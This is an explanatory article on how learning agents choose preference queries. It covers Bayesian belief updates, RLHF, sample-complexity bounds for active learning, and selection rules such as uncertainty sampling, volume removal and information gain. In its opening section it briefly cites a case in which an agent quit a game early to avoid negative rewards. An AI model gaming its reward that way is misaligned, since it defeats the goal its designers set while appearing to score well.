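# How Learning Agents Choose What to Ask People About Their Preferences

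## What does it mean for an agent to ask about preferences?

A robot or program that acts on someone's behalf needs a goal. Engineers usually supply one as a reward function, a rule that scores each outcome or behaviour by how much the person wants it, and the machine then looks for whatever scores highest. Writing a good reward function is hard. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what a suitable one would look like for a household robot or a car in city traffic. They also collect cases in which a plausible function went wrong, including one where an agent quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

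Preference learning infers a reward function from people's judgments. In passive learning, the agent, meaning any system that learns what a person wants and acts on it, learns from judgments on questions it did not choose. In active learning, the agent chooses each question itself, usually based on earlier answers. A question about preferences is called a query. The most common query is a pairwise comparison, in which the agent shows a person two options and asks which is better. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons because people struggle to demonstrate the ideal motion of a many-jointed robot arm, or to give a motion a numerical score, but can still say which of two motions they prefer.

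### The query loop

The agent starts with a probability distribution, called its belief, over the reward functions the person might have. It scores the possible queries with a formula, called its selection rule, and asks the one with the best score. When the person answers, the agent raises the probability of every reward function that made this answer likely and lowers the rest. It then either asks again or stops and acts on its updated belief. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021) presents a software library built around these parts, so that a researcher can replace the selection rule or the model of the person without changing the rest of the loop.

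Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, ran the loop with twelve people and a simulated robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a bystander. Each participant watched three example motions and then answered ten comparisons for each of two tasks, under four versions of the system. The program updated its belief after every answer, so people who answered differently saw different questions. The researchers had told everyone to prefer motions that kept the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and the bystander. They could therefore check the learned reward function against a known target, but they did not test the system on participants' own preferences.

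Several fields had developed parts of this loop before anyone used it on a robot. Statisticians working on experimental design studied which measurements would most efficiently determine an unknown quantity, and Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* takes its motto from V. V. Fedorov's 1972 work on that problem. Economists and decision analysts developed preference elicitation, in which an interviewer asks a client about hypothetical choices to work out the client's utility function. Machine learning researchers developed active learning, mostly to save on expensive labels. In 2011 two groups independently proposed training agents on comparisons of behaviour, as Kaufmann and colleagues recount, and *APRIL* (2012) combined that idea with active learning. Sadigh and colleagues then had a program generate its own comparisons for a simulated car.

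### Scores and answers

To hold a belief over reward functions, the agent needs some way of writing them down. Much of the work in robotics uses a linear reward function. The designer lists features of an outcome, the agent gives each feature a weight, and the score is the sum of weights times features:

r(A) = w₁ × f₁(A) + w₂ × f₂(A) + …

The agent knows the features and has to learn the weights. Suppose that only two features of the coffee task matter, how upright the mug stays and how far it keeps from the laptop, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Motion A scores 0.9 and 0.3, and motion B scores 0.5 and 0.9. For a person whose weights are 5 for uprightness and 2 for distance, A is worth 5.1 and B 4.3. With the weights swapped, A is worth 3.3 and B 5.5. The person's choice between A and B is therefore evidence about the weights, but only for features on which the two motions differ, since equal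 scores cancel out.

The linear form is less restrictive than it looks, because in a language model a large neural network can compute the features and a last linear layer can weigh them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list models whose internal representation of a text has from several hundred to more than twelve thousand such features. However, no choice of weights can make up for a missing feature. If the person cares about noise and no feature represents it, the agent will attribute the person's answers to other features. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore calls for agents to recognise when their representation cannot express what a person is trying to teach.

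The agent also needs a response model, an assumption about how likely each answer is, given the person's reward function. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two options have equal scores, the person is equally likely to pick either. If A scores 1 unit higher, the person picks it 73% of the time, rising to 88% for 2 units and 98% for 4. In the coffee example, the person with weights 5 and 2 picks A about 69% of the time, and the person with the weights swapped picks it about 10% of the time. Under this model, people make mistakes, and they do so more often when the options have similar scores.

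The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change its result. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal how good an option is in absolute terms, a limit that Liu and colleagues derive directly from the model.

### One update by hand

Suppose a writing assistant doesn't know whether its user wants detailed or brief answers, and initially assigns each a 50% probability. It writes a long draft and a short one, and asks which is better. The long draft is worth 4 units more than the short one if the user wants detail, and 4 units less if the user wants brevity. The user picks the long draft.

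The response model gives the probability of that choice under each hypothesis:

- If the user wants detail: 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.982
- If the user wants brevity: 1 / (1 + exp(4)) ≈ 0.018

Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the observed answer and divides by the total:

P(detail | picked long) = (0.5 × 0.982) / (0.5 × 0.982 + 0.5 × 0.018) ≈ 0.982

One choice has moved the belief from 50% to about 98%. If the user gives the same answer to a second pair of the same kind, the belief rises to 99.97%. If the user picks the short draft the second time, the two answers cancel and the belief returns to 50%.

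If the drafts differ by only 1 unit, the same choice moves the belief to 73%. If they are equally long and equally good, the belief stays at 50% whatever the user says. All three queries take the user about the same effort, but the agent learns more from some than from others, so it should choose among them carefully. One common selection rule is information gain, in which the agent estimates before asking how much an answer will reduce its uncertainty.

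The 98% figure depends on the assumptions behind it. If a user skims and picks the preferred kind of draft only 80% of the time, the assistant should be 80% sure after one choice, and an assistant that assumes 4 units will be far too confident. The user may also have picked the long draft because this one question was complicated. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* warns against treating feedback on a particular action and feedback on a general preference as interchangeable, and a click alone does not show which kind the user is giving.

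With many weights, there are infinitely many hypotheses instead of two, so programs such as those in Bıyık and colleagues' library approximate the belief with a sample of candidate weight vectors. The same rule favours the candidates that predicted the answer.

The starting belief matters too, especially when the person will answer only a few queries. One option is to form it from a few demonstrations of the task, then refine it with comparisons. Merker and colleagues object that someone busy keeping a mug away from a laptop may pay no attention to how near it comes to a bystander, and the agent will infer that the person doesn't care about that distance. Their method detects the neglected features and resets the belief about them to "don't know" before the first query. Averaged over twenty simulated set-ups, it beat the ordinary starting belief by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after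 ten. It also did better in the study with twelve people, but there the researchers gave the program the correct list of neglected features. In simulation, wrongly flagging a feature discarded good information, and the agent needed more answers to recover it.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

The best-known use of comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to fit a language model to human preferences. Liu and colleagues divide it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers. Next, people compare pairs of model outputs, and the developers train a reward model, a neural network that estimates the reward function, to predict which output people preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula links the reward model's scores to those choices. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards answers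 that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, describe the dataset of comparisons in standard RLHF as "fixed, static". Someone chooses which pairs to compare, often at random or by one rule for every prompt, and the learner has no influence on the choice. They object that this spends money on comparisons whose outcome was never in doubt. In their alternative, several models draft responses to a batch of prompts, and a reward model predicts the score of each response and how uncertain that prediction is. A selection rule then picks one pair per prompt, a judge compares the pair, and the reward model trains on the results before the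 next batch. This is the query loop again, except that the judge in their experiments is a large language model, so the results bear on the choice of pairs but provide little evidence about people.

Fixed datasets are common in RLHF, but its definition doesn't require them. The generic algorithm that Kaufmann and colleagues describe alternates between querying people and training the agent. Companies also work in rounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating the preference data, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives one reason, which is that developers need comparisons of outputs from the model they are training. However, collecting new data isn't the same as active learning. If a company gathers ten thousand new comparisons every month on pairs it drew at random, the learner still doesn't choose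 what to ask about.

### Where queries come from

A selection rule needs candidate queries, and in the simplest setting the agent picks from a pool of them. Melikidze and colleagues collect responses from 30 language models for each prompt, which makes 435 possible pairs, and their system selects one pair. A pool also provides the natural baseline for any selection rule, which is to pick queries at random from the same candidates. A more sophisticated rule is useful only if it beats this baseline.

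In a stream, items arrive one at a time, and the agent must decide whether to ask about each one as it arrives. An assistant that drafts emails all day, for example, must decide whether to interrupt its user about a reply without knowing if a more informative case will come up an hour later. The decision is hardest early on, when the agent has little basis for judging which cases are informative.

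The last option is to construct queries from scratch. The program of Sadigh and colleagues generated pairs of physically possible driving manoeuvres that targeted its remaining uncertainty. In simulated driving, it approached the right reward function faster than versions that could not generate their own pairs. An agent that constructs queries isn't limited to those in the pool, but a robot that can ask about any motion may ask about dangerous ones. For this reason, Merker and colleagues showed their comparisons in simulation. A safety filter on a real arm would have hidden the bad motions, and reward models trained without examples of bad behaviour tend to score it too highly.

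Most RLHF systems outside language modelling draw their queries from behaviour the agent has already produced. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether an agent should sometimes do things it expects to be bad because asking people about them would be informative.

### What the person does

So far, the person has only answered the agent's questions. Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop machine learning*, classify systems by who controls the learning, and in active learning the system keeps control. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, call the person in this role a "passive oracle". The role takes little effort, but it leaves some of what the person knows unused. A user who cares far more about tone than length has no way to say so to an assistant that only asks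 about length.

A person can instead choose what to show the agent. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) defines machine teaching as designing a training set that leads a learner to a target the teacher already knows. In Mirenzi and Admoni's paper, the teacher chooses two options and shows them to the learner in order of preference. A teacher who knows the answer can choose more informative pairs than a learner who is guessing, provided the teacher also knows what the learner has yet to learn. The paper's example is a family teaching a robot to set the table. One member explains the cutlery, another later corrects the position of the mugs, and the first then teaches the mugs again, unaware that the robot has already been taught this.

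In interactive teaching, the person and the agent adapt to each other. The person chooses examples or answers partly to teach the agent, and the agent's behaviour and questions show how much it has learned. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (2020) describes how the user watches the machine's responses and learns, round by round, what makes a useful example. The agent can help by reporting on its own learning. The learner in Mirenzi and Admoni's system tells the teacher what it has already understood, and in some of Merker and colleagues' conditions the robot names the feature it is unsure about before it asks a question. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) formalises this kind of exchange as a game in which the person and the agent share a reward function that only the person knows at the start.

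One system can mix these roles. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) recommends asking who picks each example and who picks its label, instead of labeling a whole application as active learning or teaching. People can also easily mistake a one-sided exchange for a mutual one. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed twenty studies of people teaching robots. In three of them, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but its gaze and apparent responsiveness led people to exaggerate their movements and change the timing of their demonstrations to help it.

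## Why can choosing the questions take fewer answers than learning from a fixed dataset?

Suppose a shopping agent has to find the highest price its user would pay for a chair, which is somewhere between $0 and $1,000. It can ask whether the user would buy the chair at a given price. The user says yes at every price up to the limit and no above it, so each answer shows whether the limit is below that price.

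A passive learner gets answers at prices drawn at random. It can conclude only that the limit lies between the highest price with a yes and the lowest price with a no. With n random prices, neighbouring ones are on average 1/n of the range apart, so the remaining error is also on the order of 1/n. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about 1/ε answers. For an error of 0.001, which is $1 here, *An Overview of Machine Teaching* puts the number on the order of 1,000. Most of those answers teach the agent nothing, just as a yes at $120 adds no information once the agent knows that the user would pay $400.

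An active learner first asks about $500. After a yes it asks about $750, and after a no about $250, so every answer halves the range that could contain the limit. After n answers, the range has shrunk to 1/2ⁿ of its original width. Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about log₂(1/ε) answers, or about 10 for an error of 0.001. The gap between passive and active learners widens as the allowed error shrinks. For an error of one in a million, the passive learner needs about a million answers and the active learner needs 20. A teacher who already knew the limit could convey it with two examples, one just below it and one just above.

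The saving comes from using each answer to choose the next question. Planning all the questions in advance would not help much, because evenly spaced prices are still 1/n apart. Castro and Nowak's *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning* counts a learner as passive if it fixes its questions before hearing any answers, even if it spaces them evenly.

### Ranking with comparisons

A price limit is a single number, but most preferences involve several features, and agents usually ask about them with pairwise comparisons. In *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, Jamieson and Nowak (2011) worked out how many comparisons it takes to learn a person's complete ranking of n items. They assume that the items have known positions in a d-dimensional space, that the person's ideal is a point in the same space, and that the person prefers whichever item is closer to that ideal. Wines, for example, might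 lie on a map with sweetness on one axis and body on the other. Linear reward functions fit the same framework, with the person's weights taking the place of the ideal point.

Without the map, a hundred wines could come in any order, and an ordinary sorting method would take about 100 × log₂ 100 ≈ 664 comparisons to find the right one. The map rules out almost all of those orders. For any two wines, a line midway between them divides the map, and people prefer the wine on the same side as their ideal. A hundred wines make 4,950 pairs, so 4,950 lines cut the map into regions, and all the people in a region share one ranking. The formula that Jamieson and Nowak use to count the regions gives 12,092,026 for 100 items in two dimensions, whereas the number of possible orders without the map has 158 digits.

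The number of possible rankings sets a minimum number of questions. A series of k yes-or-no answers has at most 2ᵏ possible outcomes. If there are more rankings than that, at least two produce the same answers, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Since 2²³ is about 8.4 million and 2²⁴ is about 16.8 million, identifying one ranking among 12 million takes at least 24 answers. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and it carries a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If the agent was already 90% sure of the answer, it gets 0.47 bits on average, and if it was 99% sure, it gets 0.08 bits. A selection rule can keep each answer close to the one-bit maximum.

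Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm comes close to this minimum by asking only questions whose answers it can't infer. It takes the items in random order and compares each new one with those it has already ranked. Before each comparison, it checks whether the line for that pair crosses the region where the person's ideal could still be. If the line misses the region, earlier answers imply the result, so the algorithm records it without asking.

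As the region shrinks, fewer lines cross it. Once the algorithm has ranked k items, the chance that it still has to ask about a given comparison with the next item is on the order of 1/k². There are k such comparisons, so the next item needs about 1/k questions. Adding 1/k over all n items gives roughly log n, and accounting for the number of dimensions, d, gives an average total on the order of d × log n. In simulations with 100 random items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never asked more than twice the minimum number of questions. Jamieson and Nowak compare this to an eye test, in which a doctor finds one prescription among millions by asking a handful of "better or worse?" questions.

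Choosing pairs at random takes far more answers. A sample identifies a region only if it includes the pairs whose lines form the region's borders, and a random sample will probably miss some of them until it includes most of the 4,950 pairs. By Jamieson and Nowak's formula, even a 50% chance of identifying the ranking of 100 items in two dimensions takes about 3,500 random pairs.

The gap is this large partly because the agent has to learn the exact ranking. An agent that only has to predict 95% of the person's choices needs far fewer random pairs, and the number is proportional to 1/error, as in the chair example. The d × log n result is also an average over all possible rankings. For some arrangements of the items, even in two dimensions, the algorithm may need at least n − 1 answers.

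### When an answer rules out only one possibility

Halving works only if the agent can find a question that splits the remaining possibilities fairly evenly. Suppose a person is comfortable only within some half-degree band between 10°C and 30°C, and a thermostat can ask only "Are you comfortable?" at one temperature at a time. If the range is divided into 40 such bands, each "no" eliminates just one, and the thermostat cannot start a binary search until it happens to get a "yes".

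In *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, Dasgupta uses narrow intervals like these to show that active learning sometimes gives no improvement. The number of questions needed depends on what the person wants. Finding a band that covers a fraction w of the range takes about 1/w questions, and binary search then locates its two edges in about log(1/ε) more. The learner therefore needs few questions for someone who is comfortable across half the range.

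The star number measures this difficulty. It is the largest number of items for which some candidate rule has, for each item, a rival that disagrees with it about that item and none of the others. For the chair it is 2. For comfort bands that can be arbitrarily narrow it is infinite, because every band is a rival to "never comfortable." *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) restates Hanneke and Yang's 2015 theorem about the star number. If answers are error-free and the learner picks from a pool, about log(1/ε) answers are enough when the star number is finite, but the worst case takes on the order of 1/ε when it is infinite. This problem is common because linear rules with two or more features have an infinite star number.

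The thermostat would do much better if it could ask "too warm or too cold?", since every answer would then show which direction the band is in. In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) give the example of a restaurant recommender that can ask for a label ("did you like this one?") or a comparison ("which of these two did you like more?"). Suppose each restaurant has two features, and a straight line separates those the user likes from those the user dislikes. In the worst case, a recommender that can ask only for labels has to ask about essentially all n restaurants, while one that can also ask for comparisons needs on the order of log n questions.

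The method works in rounds. The program picks 30 restaurants at random and asks for their labels. It then uses at most 30 comparisons to find the liked restaurant and the disliked restaurant nearest to the dividing line. Each of these two, together with its neighbours on the edge of its group, marks out a wedge in which every restaurant must have the same label. The program fills in those labels and repeats the process on the rest. Each round has at least a 50% chance of labelling half of the remaining restaurants.

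The guarantee fails with three features, because Kane and colleagues construct a set of n such items for which even labels and comparisons together take on the order of n answers. All their candidate rules rank the items in the same order, so comparisons can't distinguish the rules, and each label again eliminates only one rule. Labels and comparisons together still save answers if no item lies too close to the boundary, or if a short description specifies each item. For example, 20 yes-or-no features can describe 1,048,576 different films. Labels alone could require asking about all of them, whereas labels and comparisons together take on the order of 20² = 400 answers, apart from constant and logarithmic factors.

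Comparisons alone don't fix the problem either. Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, separate the effect of asking comparisons from the effect of choosing the questions. For general linear rules with d features and items spread evenly through a ball, they prove the following:

- A learner that chooses its questions but can ask only for labels needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) answers.
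- A learner that can also ask for comparisons, but only on randomly drawn items, needs at least on the order of 1/ε.
- A learner that chooses its questions and can ask for both needs roughly d × log(1/ε).

With 10 features and an error of one in a million, these formulas give about 80,000, 1,000,000 and 200 answers, ignoring constants. At an error of 0.001 they give about 280, 1,000 and 100, so the combination helps mainly at high precision. Hopkins and colleagues avoid the bad three-dimensional cases by assuming that the items follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve, and in general the learner has to know that distribution. Their result is close to the best possible. The matching lower bound comes from *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries* (Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis, 1990) and applies even to a learner that can ask any yes-or-no question.

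The learner still needs some labels, since comparisons give no absolute scores. Cui and Sato (2020) point out in *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* that comparisons can at most sort the items and can't show which ones are good enough.

### What wrong answers do

Binary search treats every answer as correct. If the user would pay up to $700 for the chair but mistakenly says no at $500, the agent never asks about a higher price, and its estimate ends up just below $500 even if every later answer is correct. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that ten in a row are right is 35%.

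One remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. Asking five times raises the chance that all ten decisions are correct to about 92%, but takes 50 answers instead of 10. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) analyses this method as a benchmark and then improves on it.

A better method, probabilistic bisection, keeps a belief, as in the query loop. After a yes at $500 with a 10% error rate, the agent puts 90% of its belief above $500 and 10% below. It then asks at about $722, the price that divides the new belief in half. If the first answer was wrong, later answers can move the belief back. Castro and Nowak describe a version of this method that keeps the exponential gain as long as the error rate stays a fixed distance below 50%.

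Errors raise the minimum number of answers, because a noisy answer carries less than a bit. If the chance of an error is p, each answer carries at most 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) accordingly gives log₂ n / (1 − H(p)) as the natural target for finding one position among n. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves a matching lower bound, so for large n no method with a small chance of failure can do much better on average. For 1,000 possible prices, the formula gives these numbers:

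| Chance that an answer is wrong | Bits per answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 343 |

The table assumes that errors are independent, so asking again gives the user another chance to answer correctly. A real person may repeat the mistake. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm instead asks indirectly. To decide between A and B, it has the person compare both with other items, and counts each item that falls between the two as a vote on their order. This can recover an approximate ranking, but no method can guarantee the exact one if two possible rankings differ only on one pair and the person always answers that pair wrongly.

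The table also assumes that every question is equally hard. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person choosing between two equally good options has a 50% chance of picking either, and binary search quickly leads to such questions. Castro and Nowak show that if the probability of a yes passes smoothly through 50% at the limit, the exponential gain disappears. Near the limit, halving the remaining error takes about four times as many answers in total. Mistakes there matter little because the user is almost indifferent, so Castro and Nowak weight each mistake by how clear the right answer was. After n answers, the resulting loss shrinks as 1/n for an active learner and as 1/n^(2/3) for a passive one. Ignoring constants, reducing the loss to 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 answers for the active learner and 32,000 for the passive one.

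That passive learner does not know how the user's answers depend on price. If it knows the shape of that relationship, as an agent using the Bradley-Terry model does, then answers far from the limit also help locate it, and active learning reduces the number of answers needed by only a constant factor. Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, calculate this factor for logistic regression, which has the same mathematical form as the Bradley-Terry model. Their selection rule, uncertainty sampling, asks about the item whose answer is hardest to predict with the current model.

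In Mussmann and Liang's analysis, the information an answer gives about the weights is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. This is 0.25 when yes and no are equally likely, but only about 0.02 when the model gives one of them a 98% probability. If the best model predicts most answers well, most randomly selected questions will have predictable answers and so add little information. For large datasets, and under some symmetry conditions, they find that uncertainty sampling reduces the number of answers needed by a factor between 1/(4 × error) and 1/(2 × error), where the error is the share of answers that the best model still gets wrong. The factor is 1 to 2 when the error is 25%, 2.5 to 5 when it is 10%, and 25 to 50 when it is 1%.

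They also tested the rule on 21 real datasets, from fields including healthcare and physics. Wherever the error was below 10%, uncertainty sampling needed at most a third as many labels as random selection. None of the datasets contained preference data, but the pattern suggests that choosing the questions will save few answers when even the best model predicts a user's choices poorly.

### Where large savings are possible

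An agent that chooses its questions is likely to need far fewer answers if each answer settles many other questions and few answers are wrong. It also needs good questions to choose from and a set of candidate reward functions that includes one close to the true one.

Wang and Dughmi give an example in which the number of answers needed depends on which questions the learner can ask. All the items in a pool lie on a curve, and a straight line separates the liked items from the disliked ones. The line may cut off a single item, so a learner restricted to the pool may have to ask about nearly every item. A learner that can invent items away from the curve needs only about log(1/ε) answers, because it can ask questions that split the candidate lines evenly. But they note that for narrow comfort bands, the worst case stays at 1/ε even if the learner can ask about any temperature.

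Choosing questions from a large, varied pool can work as well as inventing them. Dasgupta describes a case in which a tiny share of unusual items is enough to make binary search possible. If one item in 10,000 is useful in this way, the agent needs a pool of tens of thousands, even though it will ask about only a few dozen. A pool that size is practical when the items are unrated texts or simulated motions, which take little effort to produce compared with the effort of judging them.

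Invented questions can also be too strange to use. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (2025) describes a learner that quickly finds rare cases in bell-curve data by asking about items extremely far from the typical ones. This works when the answers contain no errors, but even an exponentially small amount of noise makes those questions useless. Kane and colleagues describe a similar problem with human annotators, citing experiments from 1992 in which learners performed poorly when they could ask too wide a range of questions.

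The last condition is that at least one candidate fits the person. If none does, even error-free answers will contradict all of them, and the agent has to find the best one from conflicting evidence. For two decades it was unclear whether active learning always helps in this situation. Hanneke (2025) proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning* that it does. The main term in the number of answers needed is always smaller than for passive learning, by a factor proportional to the best candidate's error rate. If the best candidate mispredicts 10% of answers, an active learner needs on the order of a tenth as many answers as a passive one. This saving is useful but much smaller than the hundredfold one in the chair example. The theorem is about the best possible algorithm, so a particular selection rule may do worse, and the size of the saving for neural networks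 has to be measured by experiment.

Jamieson and Nowak's test on human judgments shows how much these conditions matter. They used people's ratings of how similar 100 sounds were to one another, and their algorithm ranked the sounds by similarity to each one in turn. The ratings contained errors, and the researchers couldn't ask anyone again. A two-dimensional map fitted to the ratings disagreed with them on 23% of the comparisons. The algorithm requested about 700 comparisons per ranking, 14.5% of the total, and its rankings disagreed with the ratings on 31%. With a perfect map and error-free answers, the minimum would have been 24 comparisons per ranking.

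## How does an agent calculate which question will teach it most?

An agent looking for a price limit can ask about the middle of the range, but one learning several weights from unreliable answers has no obvious middle to ask about. It needs a selection rule that scores each possible query. The score depends on the agent's belief and its response model, which the agent uses to calculate how likely each answer is before it asks.

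The writing assistant example shows what a good score has to capture. The assistant is again unsure whether the user wants detail or brevity, but it now has to choose which of two pairs of drafts to show. The long and short drafts are 4 units apart in one pair, as before, and only 0.2 units apart in the other.

### Uncertainty sampling

Under uncertainty sampling, the rule that Mussmann and Liang analysed, the agent asks the question whose answer it finds hardest to predict. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy, written H(answer). This is the function H(p) from the calculation for wrong answers, but p is now the probability of one of the two answers, averaged over the agent's belief. Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when p is 50%.

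When the drafts are 4 units apart, the probability that the user picks the long one is 0.5 × 0.982 + 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.5. When they are 0.2 units apart, it is 0.5 × 0.550 + 0.5 × 0.450 = 0.5. Both queries score 1 bit, so the rule ranks them equally. However, an answer about the first pair moves the belief to 98%, while an answer about the second moves it only to 55%. The assistant can't predict the first answer because it doesn't know what the user wants, whereas the second is hard to predict because the user has little preference between the drafts.

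After one answer, uncertainty sampling ranks the questions in the wrong order. Suppose the user has picked the long draft from the pair that is 4 units apart. For another pair 4 units apart, the assistant now gives the long draft a 96% chance of being picked, so the entropy is only 0.22 bits. For the pair that is 0.2 units apart, it gives the long draft a 55% chance, so the entropy is 0.99 bits. Uncertainty sampling therefore picks the pair that the user can barely tell apart, and it will keep picking such pairs as long as they are available.

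*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) calls this rule maximum entropy sampling. It suits problems in which every measurement is equally noisy, because the noise then affects all the scores alike. Preference questions aren't equally noisy, since people answer some comparisons much more reliably than others. The rule did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points. It matched information gain on noise-free data and did about as well on many real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues take as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. Mussmann and Liang's results fit this pattern, since uncertainty sampling saved the most labels where the best model made few errors.

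### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose their driving queries by volume removal, and other robotics researchers adopted the rule. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate reward function. When the person answers, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that this candidate gave to the answer. The total weight shrinks, and the amount lost is the volume removed. In the version that *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) describes, the agent looks at whichever answer would remove less volume, and picks the query for which that amount is largest:

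score = min( E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] )

P(A | w) is the probability that a person with weights w picks option A, and E is the average over the belief.

If people never made mistakes, choosing a query would be binary search. Each answer would eliminate some candidates and leave the others untouched, and the best query would eliminate half the volume. But when people make mistakes, an answer can lower the weight of every candidate equally, which teaches the agent nothing about which one is right.

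This happens with the two pairs of drafts. Each hypothesis about the user starts with a weight of 0.5. If the user picks the long draft from the pair that is 4 units apart, the weights fall to 0.491 for detail and 0.009 for brevity. With the pair that is 0.2 units apart, they fall to 0.275 and 0.225. The total is 0.5 both times, so both queries remove half of the volume. The difference between the queries appears only when the agent divides the weights by their total to turn them back into probabilities. For comparisons of two options, volume removal always ranks queries in the same order as uncertainty sampling, because the average of 1 − P(A | w) is the probability of B.

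*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that showing the person two identical options gets the highest possible score. The person has to pick at random, so every candidate loses half of its weight and the agent's belief doesn't change. Ten such queries would remove 99.9% of the volume without teaching the agent anything. The rule had worked in practice only because the search for the best query usually stopped at a more useful one. Even then, the questions could be hard to answer. For example, a household robot that knows only that its user wants it to reach for plates at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second might ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better.

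### Information gain

Information gain subtracts the part of the unpredictability that comes from the person:

information gain = H(answer) − E[ H(answer | reward function) ]

The term on the left is the agent's uncertainty about the answer, as in uncertainty sampling. The term on the right is the person's own uncertainty when choosing. To calculate it, the agent supposes it knows the person's reward function, works out how unpredictable the answer would still be, and averages the result over its belief about the reward function. A query scores well if the agent is unsure of the answer but the person would not be.

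For the drafts that are 4 units apart, each kind of user picks the expected draft 98.2% of the time, which leaves 0.13 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 − 0.13 = 0.87 bits. For the drafts that are 0.2 units apart, each kind of user picks the expected draft 55% of the time, which leaves 0.993 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is 0.007 bits. The table also includes a pair of identical drafts, and a pair in which one draft is full of typing errors and both kinds of user score the clean one 4 units higher.

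| Pair of drafts | Agent's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units apart | 1 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 units apart | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Identical | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One clean, one full of errors | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 |

The clean draft is an easy choice, but the user's answer is worthless because the assistant already knows what it will be.

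The gap between 0.87 and 0.007 bits makes a large difference in practice. One answer about the first pair moves the belief from 50% to 98%. With pairs of the second kind, the assistant would reach 98% only after the person had picked the long draft 20 more times than the short one, for example 110 times to 90. Someone who wants detail picks the long draft only 55% of the time, so reaching that lead would take about 200 questions on average.

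The formula is equivalent to defining information gain as the expected reduction in uncertainty. Before the question, the assistant has 1 bit of uncertainty about the user. Either answer about the first pair moves its belief to 98% versus 2%, leaving 0.13 bits of uncertainty, so the reduction is again 0.87 bits. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the value of an experiment this way in 1956. Houlsby and colleagues call their version Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because a query scores highly when the candidate reward functions make confident predictions that disagree.

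Information gain counts every bit of information about the reward function equally, even one that would never change what the agent does. The software library from Bıyık and colleagues includes regret-based rules, which instead score queries by their effect on the agent's decisions.

### Are the questions easier for people?

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. They simulated 100 people with randomly drawn reward functions, and the agent chose its questions from 500,000 candidate comparisons. They measured how closely the direction of the learned reward weights matched that of the true ones. The agent learned faster with information gain on all four tasks.

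The simulated people gave clearly fewer wrong answers under information gain than under volume removal, especially in the first few queries, but only slightly fewer than under random selection. Much of the gap between information gain and volume removal therefore came from how hard the volume removal questions were. The simulated people also made mistakes exactly as the agent's response model assumed, and real people may not.

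Fifteen people then answered questions about the driving and tossing tasks, and twelve about a real Fetch robot arm. Each participant first ranked the features by importance, so that their answers would be consistent. They answered 30 comparisons per task, 15 from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced each one. After each comparison, they rated its ease on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the two motions apart.

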